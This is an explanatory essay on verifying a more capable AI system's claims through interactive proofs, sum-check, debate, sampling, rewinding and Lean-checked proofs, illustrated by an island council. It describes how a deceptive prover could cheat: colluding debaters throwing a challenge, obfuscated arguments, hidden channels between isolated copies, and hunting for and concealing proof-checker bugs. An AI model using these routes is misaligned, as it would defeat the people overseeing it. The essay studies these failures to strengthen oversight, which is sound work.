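In 2020 Zhengfeng Ji and four colleagues proved that MIP* = RE. The asterisk means that the provers may share entangled quantum particles, which let them coordinate their answers but not send each other messages. RE contains every problem for which an unlimited search would eventually confirm a "yes" but might run forever if the answer is "no". One such problem is whether a given program ever stops. Two entangled provers could convince a polynomial-time verifier that a program stops, even if the program would run for longer than the age of the universe first.

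All these results about several provers require that the provers cannot communicate during questioning, though they may agree on a strategy beforehand. Putting two copies of the island's system in separate vaults might satisfy this condition, but the islanders would have to rule out every hidden channel, including ones they had never thought of. Kalai considers the condition unrealistic for cryptocurrencies and possibly too strong, or too expensive, for cloud computing. It also becomes harder to enforce as the capability gap grows, because a cleverer prover is more likely to find a way to send signals between the vaults.

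### The honest prover's workload

Assuming that a prover has unlimited power is cautious if it is cheating but very unrealistic if it is honest. If the system claims that no setting obeys the 430 rules, its first sum-check message requires a sum over 2⁹⁹ settings, half as many as in the clerk's infeasible exhaustive search. An honest system could not prove that its claim was true, so the islanders could hardly hold it to a term that required such a proof.

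The general theorem requires even more time from the prover. According to Kalai, the prover's time in the original work was proportional to 2^(*S*²) for a computation that uses *S* bits of memory. For 100 bits, that is 2^10,000 steps, although a program with so little memory must stop or start repeating itself within about 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017), in *Delegating Computation*, the full version of work first presented in 2008, removed the need for an all-powerful prover for a large family of computations. The honest prover's work is polynomial in the size of the computation it has already carried out. They call their proofs "interactive proofs for muggles", after the people without magic in the Harry Potter books, because the prover no longer needs unlimited computing power.

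The protocol treats a computation as layers of additions and multiplications, with the output in layer 0 and the input at the bottom. Let Wᵢ(*a*) be the number that gate *a* in layer *i* produces. Each gate combines two gates *b* and *c* from the layer below, so

Wᵢ(*a*) = Σ [ addᵢ(*a*, *b*, *c*) · (Wᵢ₊₁(*b*) + Wᵢ₊₁(*c*)) + multᵢ(*a*, *b*, *c*) · Wᵢ₊₁(*b*) · Wᵢ₊₁(*c*) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs *b*, *c*. The factor addᵢ is 1 if gate *a* adds those two gates and 0 otherwise, and multᵢ does the same for multiplication. As in the small example, both sides extend these functions to polynomials. The verifier picks a random point for the output layer, and a sum-check reduces the claim about that point to claims about two points in the layer below. One more random question merges the two into one, and the process repeats. At the bottom the claim concerns the input, which the verifier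 already has.

Suppose the computation has a thousand layers with about a billion gates in each, or about a trillion operations in total. Naming a gate takes 30 binary digits, so each layer needs about 60 rounds of sum-check, one for each digit of *b* and *c*. The islanders' computer would read the input and complete about 60,000 short exchanges. The pattern of connections must also be regular enough that the verifier can use a short description of it instead of the full wiring diagram.

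The checker saves time only if the computation is shallow, meaning that much of it could run in parallel. If each step must wait for the previous one, there are about as many layers as steps, and checking takes as long as redoing the work. Kalai reports partial progress on long computations that use little memory, but it was unknown in 2018 whether every such computation has an equally efficient proof. Computations whose memory grows in proportion to their running time are believed to be out of reach for any single-prover method of this kind, because of the limit IP = PSPACE imposes.

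### Soundness against any prover, or only a limited one

Goldwasser and colleagues limit the honest prover's time but not a cheating prover's, so their protocol has statistical soundness, meaning that even a prover with unlimited computing power is unlikely to get a false claim accepted. To check arbitrary computations with a single prover, cryptographers settled for computational soundness, which holds only against cheating provers with limited computing power. They call these protocols arguments instead of proofs.

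Joe Kilian's 1992 method starts from the PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, which shows how to rewrite any proof in a longer form where an error anywhere appears almost everywhere. If the claim is false, a verifier who reads three randomly chosen bits of the new version has a fixed chance of detecting this, and repeating the check raises that chance. But the rewritten proof may be far too long to send. If the prover instead kept it and answered questions about it, a dishonest one could invent each answer to suit the question.

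Kilian prevents this with a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string called a hash. Finding two inputs with the same hash is apparently infeasible. The prover hashes the entries of its long proof in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash remains, which it sends to the verifier. The verifier says which entries to reveal only after receiving this top hash. The prover then sends each of those entries with the hashes that link it to the top. For a proof with a trillion entries, each revealed entry needs about 40 hashes, or 1,280 bytes if each hash has 32 bytes. The prover can't change an entry after sending the top hash unless it can find two inputs with the same hash.

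In 1994, Silvio Micali removed the need for a conversation by using the hash function itself to choose the questions. Anyone, including the clerk's sceptical grandchildren, can then check the resulting file at any time. Many blockchains use modern descendants of his scheme, called succinct non-interactive arguments (SNARGs). Kalai notes that the security proof for Micali's scheme treats the hash function as an ideal random one, and that some schemes with such a proof become insecure with any real hash function. Many later schemes instead rely on "knowledge assumptions", which suppose that an attacker can compute certain things only in a certain way, and that is a bold assumption to make about a mind that nobody on the island understands.

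Removing the conversation also gives a cheating prover unlimited private attempts. In a live exchange, the checker catches the prover if it gets a question it can't answer. When the questions are computed from the proof itself, the prover can alter its false proof slightly, see which questions result, and repeat this until it gets questions it can answer. If one attempt in 2⁸⁰ succeeds, the scheme is safe only against a prover that cannot make around 2⁸⁰ attempts.

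Statistical soundness is therefore the only kind that holds no matter how much stronger the prover is than the checker. It puts the same upper limit on the success of every possible strategy, whatever the prover's speed, knowledge or ingenuity. Computational soundness does depend on the prover's abilities. In Kalai's example, a prover who could cheat could also factor large numbers, so the guarantee covers only provers that can't factor them, and a much stronger prover might be able to.

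Using longer keys as the system improves would work only if the best attack remains slow as keys grow, and the islanders would have to guess about attacks they cannot invent. They would also have to replace keys before an attack. With sum-check, they need to choose the size of the prime only once.

Statistical soundness comes with restrictions on depth or memory, and usually requires more interaction. In Chen and colleagues' statistically sound protocols for one kind of task, the number of rounds grows with the depth of the computation, and the verifier's work grows with that depth and the number of outside queries. Their computationally sound version needs a fixed number of rounds and much less checking.

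The rewinding method of Guan and colleagues suggests that proving need not always take a lot of computation. When they replaced the cryptography in Flock, an advanced SNARG, with the verifier's power to reset the prover, the prover ran 1.8 to 2.1 times faster. But they stress that soundness fails if a cheating prover has outside storage that the verifier does not reset. A copy of the island's system beyond the data centre could serve as such storage, so the method would work only while the system kept its promise not to run one.

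### Proofs that keep secrets

A party to an agreement may be willing to show that it has complied, but not how. A zero-knowledge proof convinces the verifier that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. Goldreich and colleagues illustrate this with two isomorphic graphs. Suppose the system wants to show that the two network plans are the same except for the names in them, while keeping the renaming secret. It sends the clerk a freshly scrambled plan. The clerk tosses a coin to pick one of the two original plans and asks how to turn it into the scrambled one. If the two originals differ in more than their names, the system can answer for at most one of them, so each round catches a lie with probability at least 1/2.

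An honest system reveals only a random renaming from one of the plans. The clerk learns nothing from it, because the clerk could have produced an identical record alone by choosing the question first and then scrambling the matching plan. For the same reason, the record would prove nothing to anyone else.

Goldreich and colleagues also showed that every claim in NP has a zero-knowledge proof if secure encryption exists. The system could use one to show that it has a valid certificate for its waterworks software while keeping the design secret. The encryption protects the prover's secret from the verifier, and soundness holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power. This suits the islanders, because only the system has to rely on a hardness assumption, namely that they are too weak to break the encryption. In other schemes, secrecy is unconditional but soundness is only computational,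 so the islanders would bear the risk that the assumption fails.

### What the theorems assume

These guarantees apply only to a precisely defined claim. In the sum-check example, the clerk consulted the rules only once, to work out P(2, 3, 5), and every earlier check compared the system's messages with one another. MIT's *SumCheck* (2026), a set of lecture notes, gives a similar case in which a cheating prover passes every test except the last. If someone had copied rule 212 incorrectly, the clerk would confirm the count for the wrong set of rules. No polynomial describes every computer on earth, so the protocol cannot rule out a copy of the system running somewhere.

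A very fast verifier may not have time to read the whole claim. *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time* (Babai, Fortnow and colleagues, 1991) therefore requires the claim to be written in an error-correcting code, which spreads every detail over many places. Without the code, the prover could present a valid proof of a slightly different statement and the verifier would not notice.

Standard protocols check exact calculations, but much scientific and engineering software rounds its numbers. *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, by Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, extends one of these protocols to totals that are only approximately right. The verifier chooses a tolerance, and the chance of catching an error depends on the error's size relative to that tolerance. The classical theorems do not cover claims that depend on an oracle, such as human judgement.

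The verifier also needs random numbers that the prover cannot predict, because predicting even one lets the prover get a false claim accepted, however large the prime. Suppose the system knew that the clerk's first number would be 2. It could claim 5 settings and send 69X + 69. Modulo 101, the values at 0 and 1 add up to 5, as they should, and the value at 2 is also 5, the same as for the honest message. The system could send honest messages from then on, and the clerk would be certain to accept the false count.

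Goldwasser and colleagues stress that the verifier has to trust only its own coin tosses, and does not need to trust the prover or even know what it is. On an island where the system writes most of the software, the verifier therefore can't take random numbers from an ordinary computer, but it could use ten-sided dice. A random number for a 128-bit prime takes about 39 rolls, so the case with 100 switches would need around 3,900, which is tedious but possible.

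Lastly, the verifier must run as intended. In the theorems it is a fixed procedure that does arithmetic on messages, so flattery and threats have no effect on it, and no message can rewrite its program. Babai and colleagues saw the value of keeping this procedure small. One reliable personal computer, they wrote, could monitor "a herd of supercomputers" running powerful but unreliable software, and people need to trust only the checker. They could wire it permanently into a chip and test it separately. The islanders would have to build theirs without the system's help and keep it where the system cannot reach it. They would also have to act on its verdict when it rejects a proof, however good the system's explanation sounds.

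## Checking claims that depend on human judgement or outside facts

Sum-check works on claims that the clerk can write as a formula, but much of what the council wants to know cannot be written that way. Suppose the system delivers a report of 10,000 statements on rebuilding the harbour, and the council wants to know whether all of them are fair. The islanders trust a retired harbour engineer to judge this. At five minutes a statement, she would need 833 hours, or about five months of full-time work.

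In complexity theory, the engineer is an oracle because the clerk can get a yes or no from her but cannot see how she reaches it. The system has read a lot of writing by people like her and can predict most of her answers, but the clerk has no reason to trust its predictions. The islanders need a way to establish her verdict on the whole report while asking her about only a small part of it.

### Why the classical theorems fail

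At the end of the sum-check example, the clerk worked out P(2, 3, 5), although no switch has a position 2, 3 or 5. The clerk could do this because the rules were available as a formula. Suppose instead that one of the rules is "the engineer approves of this setting". She can judge any setting in which each switch is on or off. If the clerk asks her about a switch in position 5, she has no basis for an answer, and a number she made up would almost certainly not fit the polynomial the system has been describing. Without that last value, the clerk has nothing independent to compare the system's messages with.

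A proof system relativizes if its guarantee still holds whatever oracle the computation consults. The proof systems behind IP = PSPACE and MIP = NEXP do not relativize, and no other protocol could fix this. Richard Chang and six colleagues showed in 1994 that IP = PSPACE is false with probability 1 when the oracle's answers are random. According to Guan and colleagues, both theorems still hold if the parties can also consult a polynomial that extends the oracle. If the oracle is an engineer's judgement, the engineer would also need to give consistent answers about inputs outside the original questions, such as position 5.

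Chen and colleagues quote a rule from the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body: "in order to be relevant to AI safety, an interactive proof result must relativize." The reasoning is that often only human judgement can settle whether an AI system has acted as people intended, and nobody can write that judgement as a formula. Guan and colleagues add that nobody knows what future AI will be able to do, which favours relativizing results because their guarantees hold for every oracle.

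This is too strict as a general rule for agreements. The term about chlorine has an exact specification, so the islanders lose nothing by checking it with a method that doesn't relativize. The rule does fit the promise not to mislead the council, where people's judgement is the only standard.

### When every answer counts

Even relativizing methods have a limit. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) studies computations that consult a random oracle, one whose answers are independent of each other. (ROM stands for "random oracle model".) It proves that for some computations of *t* steps, the number of questions the verifier must ask the oracle grows in proportion to *t*. This holds even if the verifier can converse with the prover and settles for computational soundness. A companion result shows that for some claims that a solution exists,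 the prover must send about as much text as the solution contains.

To see why, suppose the system claims that the engineer would answer yes to an even number of 10,000 unrelated questions. If the claim is true, changing any single answer makes it false. Suppose also that the clerk has a method that accepts true claims of this kind at least two-thirds of the time and asks the engineer only 100 of the questions.

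Now suppose she changes her mind about one question, picked at random, which makes the claim false. A dishonest system can send the same messages that an honest one would have sent before the change. Those messages don't reveal which answer changed, so the clerk can detect the change only by asking her that question, a 1 in 100 chance. The clerk therefore accepts the false claim with probability at least 2/3 − 1/100, or about 66 per cent. To reduce this to one-third, the clerk must ask her at least a third of the questions. A clerk who wants to accept every true claim and at most 1 per cent of false ones must ask 99 per cent of the questions.

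A prover can cheat just by running the honest prover's program and telling one lie. A smaller capability gap would therefore not help the clerk, because the clerk lacks enough of the engineer's time, not cleverness.

The harbour report has the same weakness as the even number, since one unfair statement among 10,000 changes the verdict. But the theorem doesn't rule out every such check, because an engineer's answers are related to each other, unlike a random oracle's, and many conclusions don't depend on every answer. The clerk could also bring in a second prover with an interest in exposing the first.

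### Setting two provers against each other

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. Debate can settle any claim in PSPACE. A single prover can do the same without an oracle, but the debate result still holds when all parties can query the same oracle. The original model gave both debaters unlimited computing power. In 2024 Irving, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras published doubly-efficient debate, in which the honest side needs little more computing power than the task itself. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post by Brown-Cohen and Irving from the same year, explains how it works.

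Their example is a review of the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions are to search the literature, drop every study with a clear methodological flaw, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks, and then run a specified statistical analysis. Whether a flaw is "clear" is a matter of human judgement, and there may be thousands of studies to judge. The debate goes as follows:

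1. The first AI, A, writes out every step of the review, including its prediction of what a human expert would say about each study.
2. The second AI, B, points to one step that it says is wrong.
3. The verifier looks at that step alone, if necessary asking the expert one question. If the step is right, A wins, and otherwise B does.

If A's conclusion is false, at least one step must be wrong, and B can find it by redoing the work. B has no error to point to if every step is right. One question to the expert is enough, however long the review is and even if the conclusion depends on every answer. In the even-number example, B would point to the answer that had changed. The honest side needs more computation than the task itself by at most a logarithmic factor, even if the liar uses far more.

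Experts may give different answers to the same question, so the protocol has A give a probability for each verdict. The two AIs then jointly toss a coin weighted by that probability to decide how the review continues. If B disputes the probability, the verifier asks the expert the question repeatedly and compares the answers with A's figure.

Chen and colleagues object that debate assumes that both AIs have a real incentive to argue, that they are equally able, and that one of them is telling the truth. If B is weaker than A, it may miss the wrong step, and the clerk will take its failure as evidence that A is right. Nobody has to know in advance which AI is truthful, because the contest is supposed to make honesty the winning strategy for one of them. As the inventors of debate acknowledged, that depends on lies being harder to construct than to refute, which may not be true in every setting.

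Collusion between the two AIs can also defeat the check. They may hear each other, unlike the isolated provers in a multi-prover interactive proof, but they must compete. If both would gain from a false claim being accepted, B can lose on purpose by challenging a step it knows is right. The record then looks just like that of an honest defeat, and the clerk accepts the false claim after one question confirms that the step is right.

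The islanders would find this hard to prevent. If both debaters are copies of the same system, they want the same electricity, and a reward for exposing A works only if B values it more than its share of the gains from the lie. An AI from a rival maker would have less reason to help A, but the islanders can't build one as capable as the system. They would have to get it from outside, and they would then depend on two stronger parties never finding a bargain that suited both.

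### Flaws that neither side can find

A single question settles a debate only if A can write out its work in steps that a person can judge. Brown-Cohen and Irving argue that this is always possible in principle, because human judgement and the AI's work are both computations, and on a standard assumption any reasonable computer can imitate another with only a polynomial slowdown. In practice, even a polynomial slowdown can be too large. For example, a model may have learned a shortcut from its training data that it can apply in a moment, but justifying the shortcut to a person would require going back through much of the data.

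The natural remedy is to break down only the steps the debaters dispute. A writes out its reasoning in its own large steps, B challenges one of them, and A breaks that step into smaller ones, until they reach a step the expert can judge. If there are 1,000 large steps and each expands into 1,000 small ones, the full argument has a million small steps, but A has to write out only 2,000 steps: the 1,000 large ones and the 1,000 small ones within the disputed step.

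Researchers discovered a serious weakness in this version through debates between people. *Debate update*, a 2020 report by Beth Barnes and her collaborators, describes arguments that contain a fatal error which is very hard to locate. Such an argument can defeat an honest debater who knows that its conclusion is false. Barnes and her collaborators called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two secret primes, but A claims that it is prime. A divides all the possible factors into a million ranges and states, for each range, that it contains no factor. B knows that the conclusion is wrong, because computers can quickly test whether a number is prime. But at most two of the million statements are false, and B would have to factor the number to find them. If B challenges a statement at random, the chance that it is false is at most 2 in a million.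 The rules cannot let B win just by saying that there is a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest B could say the same about any long, honest argument.

Brown-Cohen and Irving considered letting B test A. B multiplies two primes it chose and asks a copy of A that has not seen the debate which range contains a factor. If the copy can't tell, A had no basis for its million statements. But this requires B to make up problems that look exactly like the real ones and whose answers it already knows. That is infeasible for some puzzles built on cryptographic hash functions, so the test cannot be a general solution.

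*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, June 2025) gives a more complete reply, in which B no longer has to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into parts, and the other, the estimator, states how probable it thinks each part is. The prover must then choose a part where it thinks the estimate is wrong, and the debate continues on that part. In the case of the 600-digit number, the estimator can say that each range is 99.9998 per cent likely to contain no factor and still reject the conclusion. To beat these estimates, the prover would have to know which ranges contain the factors, and it can't find that out any more easily than the estimator can. An honest debater can now win with about as much computing as its opponent.

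The protocol requires the honest side's argument to be stable, meaning that tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts must not swing its conclusion. UK AISI lists further gaps among its open research problems. The prover has to estimate probabilities accurately to know where to continue, and the new protocol drops the counterarguments that the 2018 version allowed. The protocol is also only one component of a safe system. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from May 2025, lists a solution to obfuscated arguments as one requirement, alongside good human input and guarantees about how thoroughly training explores possible behaviour. Even with all of these, the sketch covers only low-stakes settings, which would probably exclude an island's water supply.

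### Checking a random sample

Chen and colleagues do not use a second AI. Their main protocols apply to robust computations, whose output stays the same if a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. Suppose the council has received 10,000 letters about the harbour and wants to know whether most of them support the plan. The engineer would say that 3,500 do. To report a majority in favour, the system must misdescribe at least 1,501 letters, or 15 per cent of them. Someone who checks letters at random will soon find one that the system misdescribed.

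In general, if a false output requires at least a fraction ε of wrong answers, then *k* answers picked at random are all correct with probability at most

(1 − ε)^*k*.

For the letters, ε is 0.15. With a sample of 90, the probability is about one in two million, and the engineer can read 90 letters in a working day. The table shows how many questions she would have to answer for other values of ε.

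| Share of answers a liar must falsify (ε) | Questions for a 1 in 100 risk | Questions for a 1 in 1,000,000 risk |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 13 | 39 |
| 10% | 44 | 132 |
| 1% | 459 | 1,375 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 | 13,809 |

The formula does not include the total number of answers, so a sample large enough for 10,000 letters is also large enough for ten billion.

Sampling alone would not be enough, because the system could answer the clerk's questions truthfully and still announce a false conclusion. In one of the protocols, the system first commits to all its answers with a tree of hashes, as in Kilian's method, and then proves that those answers lead to the stated conclusion. The clerk chooses 2/ε of the answers at random only after this proof, and asks the engineer the same questions. The sample misses every false answer with probability at most 1/e², or about 14 per cent, and the clerk can repeat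 the procedure to lower the risk.

When later questions depend on earlier answers, one early lie can change every question that follows. Chen and colleagues therefore define a computation as robust if it still produces the right output when it recalculates the later questions after each wrong answer. Their statistically sound protocol for this case handles the questions in layers and makes the system send a checksum of each layer at the start, which stops it from later choosing among several nearly correct versions.

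Chen and colleagues think robustness is a natural assumption when the oracle is human judgement, because people make mistakes and a result that flips when a few of their answers change is not very meaningful. They suggest making tasks robust by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority view. They leave it to future work to find out which realistic tasks are robust.

Their case is convincing for the letters but much less so for documents, although one of their own examples is a legal contract in which every passage has to be right. Brown-Cohen and Irving mention Robert Moses, who never held elected office but drafted laws for the New York State legislature. He used a few key phrases to give himself enormous power without the politicians who sponsored and passed the laws realising it. A single unfair statement in the harbour report could do similar damage, and the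 engineer would have to read 9,900 of the 10,000 statements to reduce the risk of missing it to 1 per cent. Asking nine people about each statement would protect the council against one reader's mistake, but not against the system, which could hide an unfair statement by falsifying five of the 90,000 answers. That is one answer in 18,000, an even smaller share than before.

Another of their protocols drops the robustness requirement and instead requires an oracle that a low-degree polynomial can describe. The clerk then needs to ask the oracle only one question. The system commits to one polynomial that encodes all its questions and another that encodes all the answers. The clerk picks a random point, gets the value of each polynomial there from the system, and asks the oracle whether the second value is the right answer to the first. As in sum-check, a comparison at one random point will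 almost certainly expose a lie.

The method suits databases, because anyone can turn a table of data into such a polynomial, but nobody knows how to do this for an engineer's judgement. Even with a database, the value at a random point generally depends on every entry, so the islanders would need a trustworthy machine that held the whole database. The protocol is also only computationally sound, and it assumes that a certain lattice problem is hard. That assumption looks less safe since Anthropic published its attack on lattice cryptography.

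Every protocol that Chen and colleagues describe has two conditions. First, the oracle must be a fixed function that gives the same answer whatever the clerk has asked before. An engineer who has spent a week reading the system's persuasive prose might not meet that condition. Second, the verifier must have a description of the computation, such as the instructions for the caffeine review, even if carrying it out would take too long. Chen and colleagues leave open what to do when people cannot describe how to do the task at all. If the capability gap is permanent, there will always be such tasks, and probably more of them as the system improves.

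### Rewinding the prover

The single-prover protocols with statistical soundness require a lot of computation on the clerk's computer, and the faster ones rely on cryptography. The rewinding method of Guan and colleagues avoids both drawbacks, but it still requires robustness, so it too cannot handle the single unfair statement.

In their protocol, the system works out all the answers and a long encoded proof that they lead to its conclusion, but it sends almost none of this. The clerk then saves a snapshot of the system and asks for one entry in the proof. Before asking for another entry, the clerk restores the snapshot, so the system has no memory of the earlier question and cannot adjust its reply to fit. This has much the same effect as fixing the answers in advance, but it needs no hash function. Guan and colleagues prove that any proof that works with several isolated provers, such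 as copies of the system in separate vaults, also works with one prover that the verifier can rewind, and with the same soundness error.

They tested the protocol on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They used a small classifier as the oracle, modelled on the judge in an early debate experiment. It sees only six pixels of an image and guesses the digit correctly about 59 per cent of the time. The computation runs this classifier on many random six-pixel views of the same image and outputs whether most of the guesses are a particular digit.

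The researchers increased the number of views from 256 to 2²⁶, or about 67 million. The verifier's median number of questions to the judge stayed between 74 and 80 throughout, with a soundness error below one in a trillion. The number of questions hardly changed because, for a typical image, a liar would have had to falsify 30 to 32 per cent of the answers, whatever the number of views. Under the formula for random samples, (1 − 0.30)⁸⁰ and (1 − 0.32)⁷⁴ both come to about 4 × 10⁻¹³.

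The verifier saved computing time only at the largest sizes. With 256 views, it took about 7,000 times as long as running the computation directly. The two times were equal at around seven million views, and at 67 million the verifier took an eighth as long. The prover took about 60 times as long as a direct run. These figures understate the benefit for real tasks, because the researchers looked up the judge's answers in a ready-made table, whereas asking a person or a large model is slow and expensive. But they also treated saving and restoring the prover as taking no time, which would not be true of a large model.

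The experiment shows that the protocol runs and what resources it takes, but not that a task like this needs it. As Guan and colleagues point out, the verifier could have estimated the majority without a prover by sampling about as many views. The same is true of the letters about the harbour. A prover becomes useful when the computation does something more complicated with the answers, or uses some of them to choose later questions. Guan and colleagues also chose images for which the small version of the computation was fairly robust, so the results don't show how common robustness is.

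### What rewinding would cost the other party

Guan and colleagues have in mind a verifier that already controls the prover's machine, such as a developer training its own model. A party to an agreement is in a different position. The islanders might be able to take snapshots because they own the data centre, but the system has good reasons to refuse consent.

Anyone who can rewind the system to check a proof can also rewind it in the middle of a negotiation. The islanders could offer it 20 megawatts, note the reply, restore the snapshot, offer 19, and repeat this until they found the least it would accept. They could also try thousands of questions on the same snapshot until it revealed a secret. A party that allowed this would give up most of its independence, and the islanders would have close to the outright control that the agreement was supposed to make unnecessary.

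Both sides might accept a more limited concession. Guan and colleagues note that rewinding also works on trusted hardware or in a virtual machine, a simulated computer run as a program on a real one. The system could install a separate proving program on a sealed machine and let the clerk rewind only that. It would have to trust the islanders not to study the program for other purposes. The islanders would have to make sure the program could not store anything outside the machine, even though their opponent knows far more about computers than they do. The program would also need enough of the system's ability to predict the engineer's answers, so the less of that ability the system was willing to include, the less it could prove.

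## Proofs that people can check but do not understand

The island's term about chlorine requires a formal proof, which a machine can check without relying on anyone's judgement, so it needs neither a harbour engineer nor a rewound prover. But the islanders would have to install software at their waterworks on the basis of a proof that none of them could follow. In November 2026 mathematicians accepted a famous result in much the same way.

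On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from one well-understood series, lie on a single line in the complex plane. The zeta function encodes how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. If the hypothesis is true, the number of primes below a given size can differ from its expected value only within a very tight limit.

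Alpöge published no paper, only 175,187 files of code for the proof assistant Lean, about 17 million lines. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a prose version had passed 250,000 pages and that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the whole argument. Yet a day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof as correct. Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics, which human experts review.

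A proof that people could read did worse. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the hypothesis on the same day. Alessandro Masullo had written it without AI, and another mathematician had been reading it for months. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people, with help from AI models, had reported problems in it.

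### How a proof assistant works

In Lean, a proof is a kind of recipe. A proof that every multiple of 4 is even takes any number *n* and any *k* with *n* = 4*k*, and returns an *m* with *n* = 2*m*, in this case *m* = 2*k*. Lean then confirms that 4*k* equals 2 · (2*k*), using rules of arithmetic that it has already established. It does this once, with letters in place of numbers, so the result covers every multiple of 4. Longer proofs feed the output of one recipe into another, and Lean confirms that each output is the kind of input the next recipe needs.

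Few people write out every step of a Lean proof. Authors write short commands, and a large part of Lean called the front end expands them into a complete proof. A much smaller program, the kernel, then checks the expanded proof and rejects any step that the rules don't allow. The kernel should reject a bad proof whether it results from a bug in the front end or from something the author wrote. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), calls the front end "untrusted by design" in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*.

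The expanded proof is therefore a certificate, and the kernel is the verifier. Because the kernel makes no random choices, the islanders' grandchildren could run the check again and get the same verdict. The check is also quick, even for a proof of this size. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one program checked the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. A single thread would need about three and a half hours if the work was divided evenly among the 64. The check takes roughly 50 gigabytes of memory, which is a lot for a laptop but not for a server.

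### Four questions about a Lean proof

Eight days before Alpöge's release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had explained how to interpret the claim that someone has checked a proof in Lean, particularly if an AI wrote it. His post on the blog Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), poses four questions:

1. Does the formal statement match the intended one?
2. Does the code compile?
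3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

For the Riemann hypothesis, machines did nearly all the work on the last three. People had to judge whether the statement was the intended one, because what mathematicians write down is a program's only access to what they mean by "the Riemann hypothesis".

The formal statement takes up a line or two. It means that for every complex number *s*, if ζ(*s*) = 0, and *s* is not one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, and *s* ≠ 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. A number theorist can compare that with a textbook in a minute. But its meaning depends on how ζ is defined in Lean, and that definition depends on others. Sutherland's files contain the five statements that Alpöge proved (the other four concern relatives of the zeta function) along with the Mathlib material they depend on, which comes to 51,692 definitions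 and supporting results.

People had good reason to trust this material. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe adding the theory of these functions to Mathlib, including the formal statement of the hypothesis. They did this more than a year before anyone had a proof, so they had no reason to adjust the definitions to suit one. In the same project they proved Dirichlet's theorem, a classical result about primes, and a serious mistake in the definitions would probably have interfered with that proof.

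There is also a way to avoid the zeta function altogether. Maier notes that Alpöge's proof, combined with an existing piece of Lean, yields Robin's inequality, which mathematicians already knew to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. It says that for every whole number *n* above 5,040, the divisors of *n* add up to less than

*e*^γ · *n* · log log *n*,

where γ is a constant of about 0.577. Someone who distrusts Lean's definition of ζ can read this statement instead.

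Even a short statement can be wrong. Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem which says that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would soon notice this mistake because nobody could prove the statement, but a mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous.

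A proof may also establish less than the claim that accompanies it. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of 290 results, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main result, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed that it did.

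Compiling the code, which produces the expanded proof for the kernel, requires a large enough computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory, so the company gave him temporary access to one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. This was reasonable between people who trusted each other, but the islanders could not accept it, because their checker has to run where the system cannot reach it. For the Riemann proof, dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported file.

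The size of the proof soon became less of an obstacle. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026) reports that the original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, published a version of about 76,000 lines that an ordinary 12-core computer can build in one or two hours. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) confirmed that the short version proves exactly the same five statements.

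A library of 17 million lines could redefine a familiar symbol so that a line that looks like the Riemann hypothesis states something trivial. To rule this out, the Lean community wrote a separate file that contains only the statement and draws only on Mathlib. Two independent programs compared this statement with the theorem that Alpöge's code proves and found a match. Sutherland also listed the proof's assumptions and found only Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof has no extra assumptions or gaps.

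### Bugs in the kernel

A bug in the kernel would undermine all of this, and one came to light in July 2026. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about repeatedly halving a number if it is even, or tripling it and adding 1 if it is odd. Lean accepted the proof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker meant to catch such errors. De Moura found that the two programs had unrelated bugs. Another user traced and reported the problem three days after the false proof appeared, and Lean's developers had a fix within an hour.

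Using two checkers still made cheating harder, because the false proof needed a flaw in both. An OpenAI security system then helped Lean's developers find more mistakes in the kernel, and nanoda caught every one of them. However, de Moura also reports that Kumar could not rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. A deceptive prover could search every checker for flaws and hide what it found, just as it could hide a way to recover secret keys. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to, but the islanders need protection against a system that would do so unasked.

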